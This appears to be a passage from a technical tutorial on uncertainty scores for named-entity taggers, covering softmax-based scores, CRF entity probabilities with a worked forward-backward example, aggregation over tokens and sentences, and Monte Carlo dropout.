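# Uncertainty Scores for Sequence Labelling Models: Telling When a Tagger's Output Is Unreliable

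## What a tagger predicts and how its predictions go wrong

Sequence labelling means giving each word of a text a label from a fixed list. A model that does this is called a tagger. Organisations use taggers to remove personal data from documents, screen news and contracts for the names of people and companies, and fill databases from free text. Linguists use them to mark parts of speech. Finding names and sorting them into types is called named entity recognition (NER).

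Most taggers output a single labelling of each sentence with no indication of how reliable it is, as Singer, Sengupta and Pazdernik observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Full-Sequence and Subsequence Conformal Prediction* (2026). Any software that uses the labels then inherits the mistakes. An uncertainty score is a number that is higher for outputs that are more likely to be wrong, and it need not be a probability. Confidence is the reverse, higher for outputs that are more likely to be right. With a good score, an operator can accept the safe outputs automatically and send the doubtful ones to a stronger model or a person.

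### Labels and probabilities

Take the sentence "Paris signed with Ajax". Ajax is a football club. "Paris" may be a player of that name, or it may be the city, whose officials have signed a contract with the club. Suppose the player is the right reading. A correct tagger then produces these labels:

| Paris | signed | with | Ajax |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | O | O | B-ORG |

B marks the first token of an entity, a stretch of one or more tokens that names one thing of one type. I marks a later token in the same entity, and O marks a token outside any entity. PER, ORG and LOC stand for person, organisation and location. In "Sarah is from New York City", an example from Singer and colleagues, the words "New York City" take the tags B-LOC, I-LOC and I-LOC.

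The letters B, I and O date from 1995, when Ramshaw and Marcus used them in *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning* to mark noun phrases in a form that a program could correct one word at a time. Brackets between words are harder to correct this way because they have to pair up, so one wrong bracket can spoil the rest. With labels on words, a small local repair turns any string of labels into a valid set of phrases. Ramshaw and Marcus used B only where one phrase directly followed another, but the version now common, IOB2, puts B at the start of every entity. Some taggers add E for the end of an entity and S for a single-token entity. OpenAI Privacy Filter, a tagger for personal data that de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, has eight entity types with four position letters each, which makes 33 labels including O.

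A token is often smaller than a word. A model may split "Ajax" into two tokens and give them conflicting labels, which a further step then has to reconcile.

To choose a label, a neural tagger first turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the word and its context. Its last layer then computes one raw number per label, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

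p(label i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the logits for "Paris" are 2.0 for B-PER, 1.7 for B-LOC, 0 for B-ORG and −1 for O, ignoring the I labels. Their exponentials are 7.39, 5.47, 1.00 and 0.37, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.52, 0.38, 0.07 and 0.03. The tagger outputs B-PER, which is correct, but the label alone doesn't show how close the decision was. Most simple uncertainty scores measure that closeness from the distribution. One limitation of softmax is that the probabilities always sum to one over the listed labels, so even a word unlike anything in the training data has all its probability divided among familiar labels.

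### Scoring whole sequences and whole spans

The simplest tagger takes the most probable label for each token separately. That works well for parts of speech. For entities it can produce nonsense, because the labels constrain one another: I-PER, for instance, cannot follow B-LOC. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, therefore placed a conditional random field (CRF) on top of the network. A CRF scores a whole labelling y of a sentence X:

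s(X, y) = Σ P(token i, yᵢ) + Σ A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁)

P is the network's score for a label on a token, and A is a learned score for moving from one label to the next. The CRF turns s into a probability for the complete labelling by applying a softmax over every possible labelling. With three entity types there are seven labels, so our four-word sentence has 7⁴ = 2,401 possible labellings. Because A links only neighbouring labels, an efficient algorithm can find the best labelling and compute the softmax's denominator without listing them all. Adding up the probabilities of all the labellings in which "Paris" gets B-PER gives the probability of that label for that one token.

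Singer and colleagues chose a CRF partly because one entity in a sentence gives information about the others. For example, "is from" suggests a person before it and a place after it. But the transition scores can carry little of that information. Under the equations Singer and colleagues use, once "signed" and "with" have the label O, the label of "Ajax" has no influence on the label of "Paris". The model can use the clue that clubs sign players to label "Paris" only through the network underneath the CRF.

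Privacy Filter combines the two approaches. Its training optimises each token's label, and a separate decoder then searches for the best legal sequence of labels for the whole text. Users can adjust six decoder settings to redact more or less. The decoder may pick a label that was not the token's most probable one, in which case a score computed from the top token probability would describe a label that is not in the output.

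Span-based taggers, the other main family in the overview that *Meddies-PII* (2026) gives, skip the position letters and score stretches of text directly. In GLiNER, which Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023) introduced in *GLiNER*, the user supplies the entity types in plain words, such as "person" or "city". The model turns each type t into a vector q, and each stretch from word i to word j, up to twelve words long, into a vector S. The score of the pair is

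φ(i, j, t) = σ(Sᵢⱼ · q_t)

where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Our sentence has ten stretches, so three types give thirty scores. GLiNER discards every pair at 0.5 or below, then repeatedly takes the highest-scoring stretch that does not overlap one already chosen. Its successor GLiNER2, from Zaratiana, Pasternak and colleagues (2025), in *GLiNER2*, also accepts a description of each type and runs on an ordinary processor.

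GLiNER's training makes it reasonable to read φ as the probability that the stretch is of that type, but unlike softmax probabilities, the probabilities for different types do not have to sum to one. "Paris" could get 0.7 as a person and 0.6 as a place, or 0.2 as each. A formula that expects a single distribution over types therefore needs some adaptation before it can be used with GLiNER.

Language models can also identify entities by writing them out as a list. They assign probabilities to the text of that list, including its brackets and quotation marks.

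### How an entity can be wrong

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong type | "Paris", the player, marked as a place |
| Wrong boundary | "New York" marked instead of "New York City" |
| Invented | "signed" marked as an organisation |
| Missed | "Ajax" left unmarked |

A tagger can also get both the boundary and the type of an entity wrong. Xi, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition*, give this combined error its own category. They pair each predicted entity with at most one reference entity that shares words with it, then compare the two. They count unpaired predicted entities as spurious and unpaired reference entities as missed.

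Rules like these affect the error count. *Automated Testing and Improvement of Named Entity Recognition Systems* (2023) gives the example of a commercial tagger that split the name "Project Atratum" into two entities of different types. A person would see one mistake, but one-to-one pairing matches one fragment to the correct entity and counts the other as a spurious entity. Similarly, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, count a wrong type or boundary twice, as a false entity and as a missing one. Two evaluations of the same tagger can therefore produce different counts of the errors that an uncertainty score should have caught.

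The harm an error does depends on how the tagger's output is used. When a tagger is used to remove personal data, a missed name exposes someone, while text wrongly tagged as a name is deleted even though a reader may need it. If the tagger marks only "New York" in "New York City", a system that links names to database entries may link it to the state instead of the city.

Missed entities are harder to score for uncertainty than invented ones, which appear in the output with a score attached. Because a missed entity is absent from the output, any score for it has to come from the tokens marked O or the spans the tagger discarded.

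All of this assumes that the reference annotations are correct, but they contain errors too. When de Bourcy and colleagues manually reviewed their tagger's apparent errors on a public test set, they found that many were annotation errors.

### Tokens, entities and sentences

Suppose the tagger wrongly marks "Paris" as a place and gets everything else right. Its error rate is then 25% by token (one of four is wrong), 50% by entity (one of two) and 100% by sentence.

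The gap between token accuracy and sentence accuracy widens as sentences get longer. If each token had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a twenty-token sentence would be entirely right only 82% of the time. Most tokens in ordinary text are also easy O's, which make any token-level figure look better. A claim that a score "finds errors" therefore means little unless it specifies the unit, such as a token or a whole sentence.

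Tokens, entities and sentences also each need their own score. A token's score can come from its own distribution, but an entity of several tokens needs a rule for combining theirs. For a tagger built on the language model BERT, Zheng and colleagues average the top probability over the entity's words, using the first piece of each word. They score a sentence by the confidence of its least certain entity. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) instead uses the mean uncertainty over all the sentence's tokens.

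Averaging uncertainty over tokens dilutes the effect of one doubtful word in a long sentence. If a token's uncertainty is one minus its top probability, "Paris" has an uncertainty of 0.48. If every other token has 0.01, the mean is about 0.13 in a four-token sentence but about 0.02 in a forty-token sentence, although the risk from "Paris" is the same. The least-certain-entity rule avoids this dilution, but it gives high confidence to a sentence in which the tagger found one entity confidently and missed another. When the output contains no entities, the rule cannot be applied, and Zheng and colleagues use the probability of the whole output instead.

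The right unit to score is usually the one somebody will act on, such as the sentence if a reviewer reads whole sentences, or the entity if the reviewer confirms names one at a time.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A tagger's predictions can be uncertain for different reasons. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from ambiguity or noise in the text itself. For example, "Paris signed with Ajax" has two readings, and even a tagger with unlimited training data would have to divide its probability between them. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from too little training data. If "Ajax" never appeared in the training data, the tagger's prediction for it may be uncertain, even though no football follower would find the word difficult.

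Ulmer and colleagues illustrate the difference between data uncertainty and model uncertainty with the Italian word *canali*, which can mean "canals" or "channels". Its mistranslation in the nineteenth century led to the idea that Mars had canals. Without context, both translations are valid, which creates data uncertainty. A translation system trained on only one of the meanings also has model uncertainty, which more training examples would reduce.

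Separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty is useful because the first calls for more context or a human decision, and the second for more labelled examples. But the line between them is not firm. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that extra information about each case can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. A tagger that also read the previous sentence, "The striker flew in on Monday", would have much less trouble with "Paris".

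More data does not always remove a model's uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not noise remains after any amount of data of the kind met in deployment, yet disappears after a single observation of another kind. An analogue in tagging might be uncertainty about whether the annotators label a football club referred to only as "Paris" as a place or an organisation. If the available text never includes such a case, more of that text will not help, but one line of the annotators' guidelines would.

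Definitions of model uncertainty also conflict. Suppose only two models remain plausible, one certain that "Paris" is a person and the other certain that it is a place. *Position* (2025) uses a case like this to show that model uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many plausible models are left. Some researchers have concluded that the field should stop separating model uncertainty from other kinds, while others keep the distinction and blame particular mathematical frameworks for the conflict.

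In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) instead derive the usual measures from the choice of model and loss function. This gives a disagreement term and an average-entropy term, both computable from predictions alone, and a third term for the distance between the model and reality, which generally can't be computed without knowing the truth. Probably the most useful point in the debate for someone building a system is that the split is a helpful guide to causes, but establishing that a tagger is right requires labelled text and can't be done with a formula applied only to the tagger's own outputs.

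### Three questions about a score

People who call an uncertainty score "good" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own test.

- Does it rank errors, placing wrong outputs above right ones?
- Is it a correct probability, so that outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time? This property is calibration.
- Does it notice unfamiliar text, rising when the input differs from the training data?

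A score can pass the ranking test and fail badly as a probability. Imagine a tagger that produces four entities:

| Output | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "Sarah", person | 0.99 | yes |
| "New York City", place | 0.97 | yes |
| "Ajax", place | 0.95 | no |
| "Paris", place | 0.93 | no |

The ranking is perfect, because a cut-off at 0.96 separates the right entities from the wrong ones. But the scores are far off as probabilities, since average confidence is 96% and accuracy is 50%. An adjustment can change the probabilities without changing their order. For example, *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) rescales softmax outputs, which changes the calibration error but not the ranking measures. The reverse failure occurs if all four entities have a confidence of 0.5. Calibration is then exact, but an operator cannot use the score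 to choose which two to check.

Detecting unfamiliar text is another separate task, because familiar text can be hard to tag and unfamiliar text can be easy. "Paris signed with Ajax" could be hard even for a tagger trained on sports pages, while "Dr Smith saw the patient" could be easy even if it came from a hospital record unlike anything in training. A score that tracked only novelty would flag the second sentence but not the first. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, tests GLiNER's confidence separately for ranking, calibration and sensitivity to novelty. Ulmer and colleagues also separate these properties. They compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar text only to check the scores, and do not recommend using them to detect unfamiliar text.

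Which test matters most depends on how the score will be used. Sending the worst tenth of outputs to a reviewer requires only a good ranking. A rule such as "accept anything above 95%" also requires calibration, particularly near the cut-off. Detecting a change in the incoming documents requires a score that responds to unfamiliar input, even while the tagger still gets most of it right.

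## Scores from one pass: probability, margin and entropy

Running a tagger once over a text gives a probability for each possible label of each token, and simple arithmetic turns those probabilities into uncertainty scores. The scores need no retraining and almost no extra computation, but any error in the probabilities carries over into them.

### Three scores for one token

Suppose a tagger gives "Paris", in "Paris signed with Ajax", a probability of 0.50 for person, 0.35 for place, 0.10 for organisation and 0.05 for O. Each type's figure adds together its B and I labels. If p₁ is the highest probability and p₂ the second highest, the usual scores are:

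- Least confidence: 1 − p₁ = 1 − 0.50 = 0.50
- Margin: p₁ − p₂ = 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15
- Entropy: −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230 + 0.150 = 1.09

Entropy here is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. With four labels, it ranges from 0, when one label has all the probability, to ln 4 ≈ 1.39, when all four are equally probable. If the tagger runs several times, the operator can average the distributions and then apply the same formula. A small margin means high uncertainty, so in *Focusing on potential named entities during active label acquisition*, Sapcı, Kemik and colleagues (2021) subtract the margin from one to get a score that rises with uncertainty, as the others do. Here that score is 0.85.

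With only two labels, all three scores put tokens in the same order. With more labels they can disagree. Suppose "Ajax" gets 0.55 for organisation and 0.15 for each of the other three labels:

| Score | "Paris" | "Ajax" | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.45 | "Paris" |
| Margin | 0.15 | 0.40 | "Paris" |
| Entropy | 1.09 | 1.18 | "Ajax" |

Least confidence is the natural default for finding errors. If the probabilities are accurate, the least-confidence score, 1 − p₁, is the chance that the label is wrong, and no other score computed from the same distribution can rank errors better. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels, which doesn't affect whether the chosen label is right. But real probabilities are rarely accurate, so entropy or margin may do better on a particular tagger, and only a test on labelled text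 can show whether they do.

The margin suits a reviewer who has to choose between two candidate labels, but it doesn't show how probability is distributed among the rest. If a tagger with 33 labels gave its top label a probability of 0.20 and the runner-up 0.05, the margin would be 0.15, the same as for "Paris", although the probability would be spread over far more labels.

Entropy depends on the label list. If the 0.50 for person consists of 0.30 for B-PER and 0.20 for I-PER, counting them separately raises the entropy of "Paris" from 1.09 to 1.43. The higher value is useful if boundary errors matter, but misleading if only the entity type matters. The maximum entropy also grows with the number of labels, reaching 3.50 nats for 33 labels, so entropies from taggers with label lists of different sizes are not comparable unless one divides each by its own maximum.

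Because a decoder may not output the most probable label, Sapcı and colleagues include a fourth score, one minus the probability of the label the decoder assigned. If a decoder marked "Paris" as a place, this score would be 0.65, while least confidence would stay at 0.50.

Taggers that classify whole spans can use the same formulas without combining scores across words. The tagger in *LinkNER*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), produces one distribution for every span of text up to a maximum length, so a three-word entity has a single least-confidence or entropy score.

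### From tokens to entities and sentences

A tagger that labels tokens needs a rule for combining their scores. Suppose it tags "New York City" correctly, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 for the three labels it chose:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Minimum probability | lowest of the three | 0.60 |
| Mean probability | 2.45 / 3 | 0.82 |
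| Sum of uncertainties | 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.40 | 0.55 |

The product is the chance that all three labels are right if errors on different tokens are independent. They usually aren't, since a tagger that misreads "New" will probably misread "York" too. If the token probabilities are accurate but the errors aren't independent, the chance that the whole entity is right lies between 0.45 (one minus the sum of the token uncertainties) and 0.60 (the lowest token probability). The mean of 0.82 is well above that range, so it isn't the probability that the entity is right, though it may still rank entities usefully.

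The choice of rule matters more for sentences, because they vary so much in length. If every token scores 0.99, the product falls from 0.82 for 20 tokens to 0.67 for 40, while the mean stays at 0.99.

Much of the research on this effect comes from active learning, in which a tagger's uncertainty determines which sentences people annotate next. *Deep Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition* (2017) reports that ranking by whole-sequence probability selected too many long sentences, which take more work to annotate. To correct this, it divides the logarithm of that probability by the number of words. Sapcı and colleagues point out that dividing by length can overcorrect, so that the early and middle rounds select very short sentences and yield few annotated tokens. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, Settles and Craven (2008) see no reason to discourage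 long sentences that contain more information, and propose summing the token entropies without dividing by length.

When the goal is to catch errors, longer sentences should often score as more uncertain. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the 40-token sentence has a 33% chance of containing a mistake and the 20-token sentence 18%. An operator who accepts or rejects whole sentences needs a score that reflects this difference. If a reviewer's time grows with the number of words, the mean is more useful because it estimates errors per word, which is the same for both sentences.

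Dividing by length does not always remove its effect on an uncertainty score either. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found that, for text generated by language models, uncertainty based on whole-sequence probability rose with length, while mean token entropy fell. For translation, where quality hardly changed with length, they fitted a straight line to uncertainty against length and subtracted it from the uncertainty scores. The same correction could make a tagger's sentence scores worse, because longer sentences contain more errors. For tasks where quality depends on length, they add the quality trend back, but estimating that trend requires labelled examples.

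O tokens also distort sums and means. In the three English datasets that Sapcı and colleagues used, only 17%, 12% and 8% of tokens belonged to entities. The 8% figure is from a disease-name dataset whose sentences average about 25 tokens, two of them in entities. If each of the 23 O tokens in such a sentence has an uncertainty of 0.02, they add 0.46 to the sum, more than an entity token with a high uncertainty of 0.40.

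Language models that write out entities as a structured list have a similar problem, because they give the brackets and field names a probability near 1 whatever the text. Zheng and colleagues found that the average probability over the whole output stayed above 0.9 on tweets even when the output was wrong. They instead take the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the entity's own text, which would give 0.80 for "New York City".

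Scoring a sentence by its least certain token keeps easy tokens from diluting the score. But a sentence with one doubtful token can get the same score as a sentence with five, and a long sentence is more likely to contain one. The choice may matter less in practice than these examples suggest, since Ulmer and colleagues report similar results from the mean and the maximum uncertainty over a sequence.

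### Entity probabilities from a CRF

A CRF tagger defines a probability for every complete labelling, so it can score an entity without rules of thumb. The model's exact probability for an entity is the sum of the probabilities of all the labellings that contain it. Culotta and McCallum (2004), in *Confidence Estimation for Information Extraction*, showed how to compute this sum without listing the labellings. They extended the forward-backward algorithm, the standard way to compute probabilities for single tokens.

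A small example shows the steps. Take a tagger that marks only organisations, with the labels B, I and O, and the text "Ajax Amsterdam won". The club's name could be "Ajax Amsterdam" or just "Ajax". A CRF's score is a sum, so its exponential, the weight of a labelling, is a product with one factor per token and one per transition. Suppose the token factors are:

| | B | I | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajax | 2 | 0 | 1 |
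| Amsterdam | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| won | 0 | 1 | 9 |

A text cannot start with I, so that factor is 0. All transitions have a factor of 1 except O to I, which is illegal and has 0. Only eight labellings have any weight:

| Labelling | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B I O | 54 | 0.375 |
| B O O | 36 | 0.250 |
| B B O | 18 | 0.125 |
| O O O | 18 | 0.125 |
| O B O | 9 | 0.063 |
| B I I | 6 | 0.042 |
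| B B I | 2 | 0.014 |
| O B I | 1 | 0.007 |
| Total | 144 | 1 |

A real sentence has far too many labellings for such a table, but the algorithm reaches the same figures:

1. The forward pass goes from left to right and adds up, for each label, the weights of all partial labellings that end with it. For "Ajax" these are 2 for B and 1 for O. For "Amsterdam" they are 1 × (2 + 1) = 3 for B, 3 × 2 = 6 for I (which can only follow B here) and 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 for O. For "won" they are 1 × (3 + 6) = 9 for I and 9 × (3 + 6 + 6) = 135 for O. The last two add up to 144, the total weight Z.
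2. The backward pass goes from right to left and adds up the weights of everything that can follow each label. After B or I on "Amsterdam" this is 1 + 9 = 10. After O it is 9, because I cannot follow.
3. Multiplying the forward and backward values for "Amsterdam" and dividing by Z gives 30/144 = 0.21 for B, 60/144 = 0.42 for I and 54/144 = 0.38 for O. These are the token's marginals, the probabilities of its labels whatever the other tokens' labels are.
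4. For the entity "Ajax Amsterdam", a second forward pass keeps only the values that fit it: B on "Ajax", I on "Amsterdam", and anything except I on "won". The values are 2, then 6, then 54, so the constrained total Z′ is 54. The probability of the entity is Z′/Z = 54/144 = 0.375.

The condition on "won" is easy to forget, but without it the result would be 60/144 = 0.42, which includes the labelling in which "Ajax Amsterdam won" is a single name.

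Multiplying the marginals for B on "Ajax" (0.81) and I on "Amsterdam" (0.42) gives 0.34. This is too low because "Amsterdam" can have I only if "Ajax" has B, so the product counts the same doubt twice. In Culotta and McCallum's tests on contact details from web pages and emails, the constrained calculation tracked correctness better than the product did.

The example also shows that the best labelling may not contain the most probable entity. Three labellings mark "Ajax" alone as a name, and their combined probability is 56/144 = 0.39, slightly higher than that of "Ajax Amsterdam". An interface that offers a reviewer alternatives could compute this combined probability for each one.

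These scores take little computation. Calculating all the marginals takes time proportional to the number of words times the square of the number of labels, the same as finding the best labelling (Mejer and Crammer, 2011, *Confidence Estimation in Structured Prediction*). Each entity then needs one more forward pass. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) notes that the constraints can also cover several separate stretches of text, so one calculation can give the probability that two entities are both right.

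Singer and colleagues use an approximation instead. They find the 100 highest-scoring labellings, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and sum those that contain the entity. In their illustration with "Sarah is from New York City", the top labelling has a probability of 0.48 and the next 0.28. Both mark "New York City" as a place, so that entity's score is 0.76. They label "Sarah" differently, which is why the entity's score is much higher than the top labelling's probability.

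Dropping the remaining labellings inflates the result. If the "Ajax Amsterdam" calculation kept only the top two, the entity's probability would rise from 0.375 to 54/90 = 0.60. Keeping 100 labellings causes much less distortion, but the distortion is greatest for long, ambiguous sentences, which most need flagging. Singer and colleagues need the list anyway to build sets of possible labellings, but someone who only wants a probability can get it exactly from the forward pass.

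### The gap to the next-best labelling

Another score is the difference in probability between a sentence's two best labellings, which Settles and Craven include among their methods. For "Ajax Amsterdam won" it is 0.375 − 0.250 = 0.125. Every labelling of a long sentence tends to have a low probability, so the difference shrinks with length even if the best labelling is many times more probable than the next. Culotta and McCallum also tested the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for "Ajax Amsterdam won" and does not have this problem.

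Neither figure shows which word is in doubt. Mejer and Crammer compute a gap for each word by forbidding its chosen label, finding the best labelling that remains, and subtracting that labelling's score from the original labelling's score. In our example, the gaps are 1.10 for "Ajax", 0.41 for "Amsterdam" and 2.20 for "won", so the doubt is mainly about "Amsterdam". The method works even for taggers that produce scores but no probabilities. The gaps only allow comparisons, because a gap of 0.41 does not correspond to any particular chance of error.

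A gap reflects only one alternative. A sentence with one strong alternative can have the same gap as a sentence with fifty equally strong ones, although the second is more likely to be wrong. Mejer and Crammer also tried taking the K best labellings and counting how many agree with the output on each word. With K = 4, the label I on "Amsterdam" gets a confidence of 1/4, well below its marginal of 0.42. The list always contains K − 1 alternatives, and a plain count gives each the same weight however unlikely it is, so Mejer and Crammer also tested a version that weights each labelling by its score.

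The entropy of the distribution over whole labellings takes every possible labelling into account. Settles and Craven consider it more suitable for most sequence labelling tasks than the sum of token entropies, and they compute it exactly in time comparable to decoding. For "Ajax Amsterdam won", the entropy over whole labellings is 1.63 nats, while the token entropies add up to 1.79. The sum is higher because it counts uncertainty shared between tokens more than once.

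### Entities the tagger missed

An entity that the tagger misses has no entity score. In Singer and colleagues' illustration, the top labelling marks "Sarah" as O, so a list of entity scores would contain 0.76 for "New York City" and nothing for "Sarah". But the second labelling marks her as a person, so the O on "Sarah" has an uncertainty of at least 0.28.

The score for an O token is one minus the probability of O, which is the total probability of all the entity labels. If "Ajax" has 0.55 for O, 0.30 for organisation, 0.10 for person and 0.05 for place, its score is 0.45. For a missed name of several words, the highest token score is a sensible choice, since adding the scores would count one possible miss several times. A CRF can do better by using the constrained forward pass to compute the probability of the unmarked name directly. It can also compute the probability that every token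 marked O is O, by fixing all of them to O and leaving the other labels free.

Including O tokens gives reviewers many more tokens to check. In text where 92% of tokens are O, a thousand tokens include 920 that might belong to a missed entity. Flagging 5% of them gives a reviewer 46 tokens to check, most of which will probably be correct. O tokens therefore usually need their own threshold, which depends on how much harm a missed entity does. Leaving them out also distorts any estimate of the tagger's quality. The procedure in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) for estimating accuracy from a sample of checked labels keeps all O tokens in the pool, because missed entities are found only when a checker changes an O to an entity label.

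Span-based taggers compute scores for the stretches they reject, but these scores are lost unless the software stores them. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) describes one design in which each word gets separate probabilities of starting, ending and being inside an entity of a given type. The tagger accepts a stretch only if all the relevant probabilities exceed a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the tagger leaves out a name with 0.9 for its start, 0.8 for its end and 0.45 for a word inside it. Storing the lowest relevant probability for each rejected stretch would let an operator review the near misses.

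If the tagger gives O a probability of 0.999 on a name, however, no score based on that probability will reveal the miss.

### Why a tagger can be confident and wrong

*Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026) gives an example of a confident error by a tagger that finds biomarkers in medical notes. In "Patient is treated for ER positive breast carcinoma", "ER" means oestrogen receptor, and the tagger correctly marks it as a biomarker with a probability that rounds to 1.0. In "Patient reported severe chest pain admitted to ER", it means emergency room, but the tagger still marks it as a biomarker, with a probability of 0.999. The error has a least-confidence score of 0.001, a margin of 0.998 and an entropy below 0.01 nats. Any threshold that flagged it would also flag almost every other prediction.

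One cause is that softmax depends on the scale of the logits. With the logits from the earlier "Paris" example (2.0, 1.7, 0 and −1), the top label has a probability of 0.52. Multiplying all four by ten raises it to 0.95 without changing the order of the labels or their relative distances. Training pushes logits apart because the usual loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct label approaches one. An unfamiliar word can then produce large logits because its vector lies far out in a direction that the last layer associates with some label. Jiwani and colleagues also note that the top probability sometimes reaches exactly 1.0, so it can't be used to rank those outputs.

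Another cause is that two different inputs can produce nearly the same vector in the final layer, as may happen with the two senses of "ER". If the vectors match, the logits match too, and no formula applied to the logits can separate the right output from the wrong one. Jiwani and colleagues cite earlier work that found this overlap to be a more important source of failure than extrapolation by softmax.

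Adding a CRF does not remove overconfidence, because the CRF computes its probabilities from the same network's scores. *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (Nguyen and O'Connor, 2015) reports that even a simple part-of-speech CRF, without a neural network, was overconfident in its token marginals. Low confidence is also ambiguous, because a single pass cannot separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty.

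Softmax discards one piece of information from that pass, the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 3 from each of the four "Paris" logits leaves every probability unchanged. Ulmer and colleagues include a score that keeps the level, K / (K + Σ exp(zᵢ)), where K is the number of labels and z the logits. For "Paris" it is 0.22 with the original logits and 0.85 after the subtraction. They reason that this score might be more informative on unfamiliar text, where probabilities tend to saturate. But the level has no effect on the loss, so ordinary training does not control it, and a low level does not necessarily mean that a word is unfamiliar.

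Jiwani and colleagues look at the neighbouring tokens instead. In the breast cancer sentence, "positive" has a probability of 0.048 for continuing a biomarker, and "breast" and "carcinoma" also have small non-zero probabilities. In the emergency room sentence, every other token's probability rounds to zero. They summarise the label probabilities around each predicted entity, giving nearby tokens more weight. They then train a decision tree on this summary and other features to classify predictions as strong or weak. This cut false positives by 50% to 90% across their clinical taggers.

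That approach needs predictions that people have already marked as right or wrong, and extra features do not always help. Culotta and McCallum trained a classifier on the constrained probability together with the entity's length, its label and whether it appeared elsewhere in the record. The classifier did no better than the constrained probability alone.

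## Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

Two taggers trained on the same data from different random starting points make somewhat different mistakes. If several versions of a tagger disagree about a label, that label may be wrong, even if each version is confident. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the tagger, each trained separately. Monte Carlo dropout uses one trained network and runs it several times, switching off different random parts each time. Both methods can reveal some errors that a single pass misses, but they need more computation.

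### Running a tagger with dropout

Dropout started as a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each training step, which discourages overfitting (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019, *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*). After training, every unit is normally on. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving dropout on after training, running the network several times on the same input and comparing the outputs. This requires no change to training, so it works with any existing tagger trained with dropout.

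For a tagger the procedure is:

1. Run the tagger once with dropout off and keep its output. These are the labels to score.
2. Switch on the dropout layers, normally at the rate used in training.
3. Draw a random mask, which is the list of units to switch off, and run the tagger on the text.
4. Repeat step 3 with new masks until there are T passes.
5. Either average the label probabilities over the passes, or decode each pass into its own labelling.
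6. Match the entities across passes and compute a score for each.

Step 2 requires choosing which dropout layers to switch on. A Transformer, the type of network behind BERT, has dropout after its embedding layer, in its attention heads and before its final classifier. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, switch on all of them, because earlier work had found that standard Monte Carlo dropout beat a single-pass score only when every dropout layer was on.

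The mask in step 3 can be the same for every token or different for each. Gal and Ghahramani, in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue for using the same one, because a mask represents one setting of the network's weights and the network applies the same weights at every position. When they drop input words, "the dog and the cat" can lose both occurrences of "the" or neither. Their argument concerns recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Standard dropout layers in Transformers draw separate values for each position, so a shared mask usually needs extra code. The code is worth writing if the operator wants to compare whole labellings, because each labelling then comes from one consistent network.

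Vazhentsev and colleagues use 20 passes with a dropout rate of 0.1, while others use eight or ten passes. If an entity would appear in half of all possible passes, the share observed in eight passes has a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for 20 passes and 0.05 for 100. With eight passes, the share can also take only nine values, so many entities tie.

### Averaging or decoding each pass

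Averaging the probabilities token by token can produce a labelling that no pass supports. Suppose two passes give these probabilities for "Ajax Amsterdam":

| | "Ajax": B | "Ajax": O | "Amsterdam": I | "Amsterdam": O | Top labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | B I |
| Pass 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | O O |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | O I |

Each pass gives a legal labelling, but the average gives O I, which is illegal.

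An effect like this may explain a result in *Quantifying Uncertainties in Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Xiao and Wang, 2019). Xiao and Wang trained a recurrent tagger on CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news articles with four entity types, and measured F1, which combines the share of predicted entities that are correct with the share of real entities found. They also tried a version that predicts data uncertainty by outputting both a value and a variance for each logit.

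| Tagger | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5 |
| With Monte Carlo dropout | 76.5 |
| With predicted data uncertainty | 79.6 |
| With both | 78.5 |

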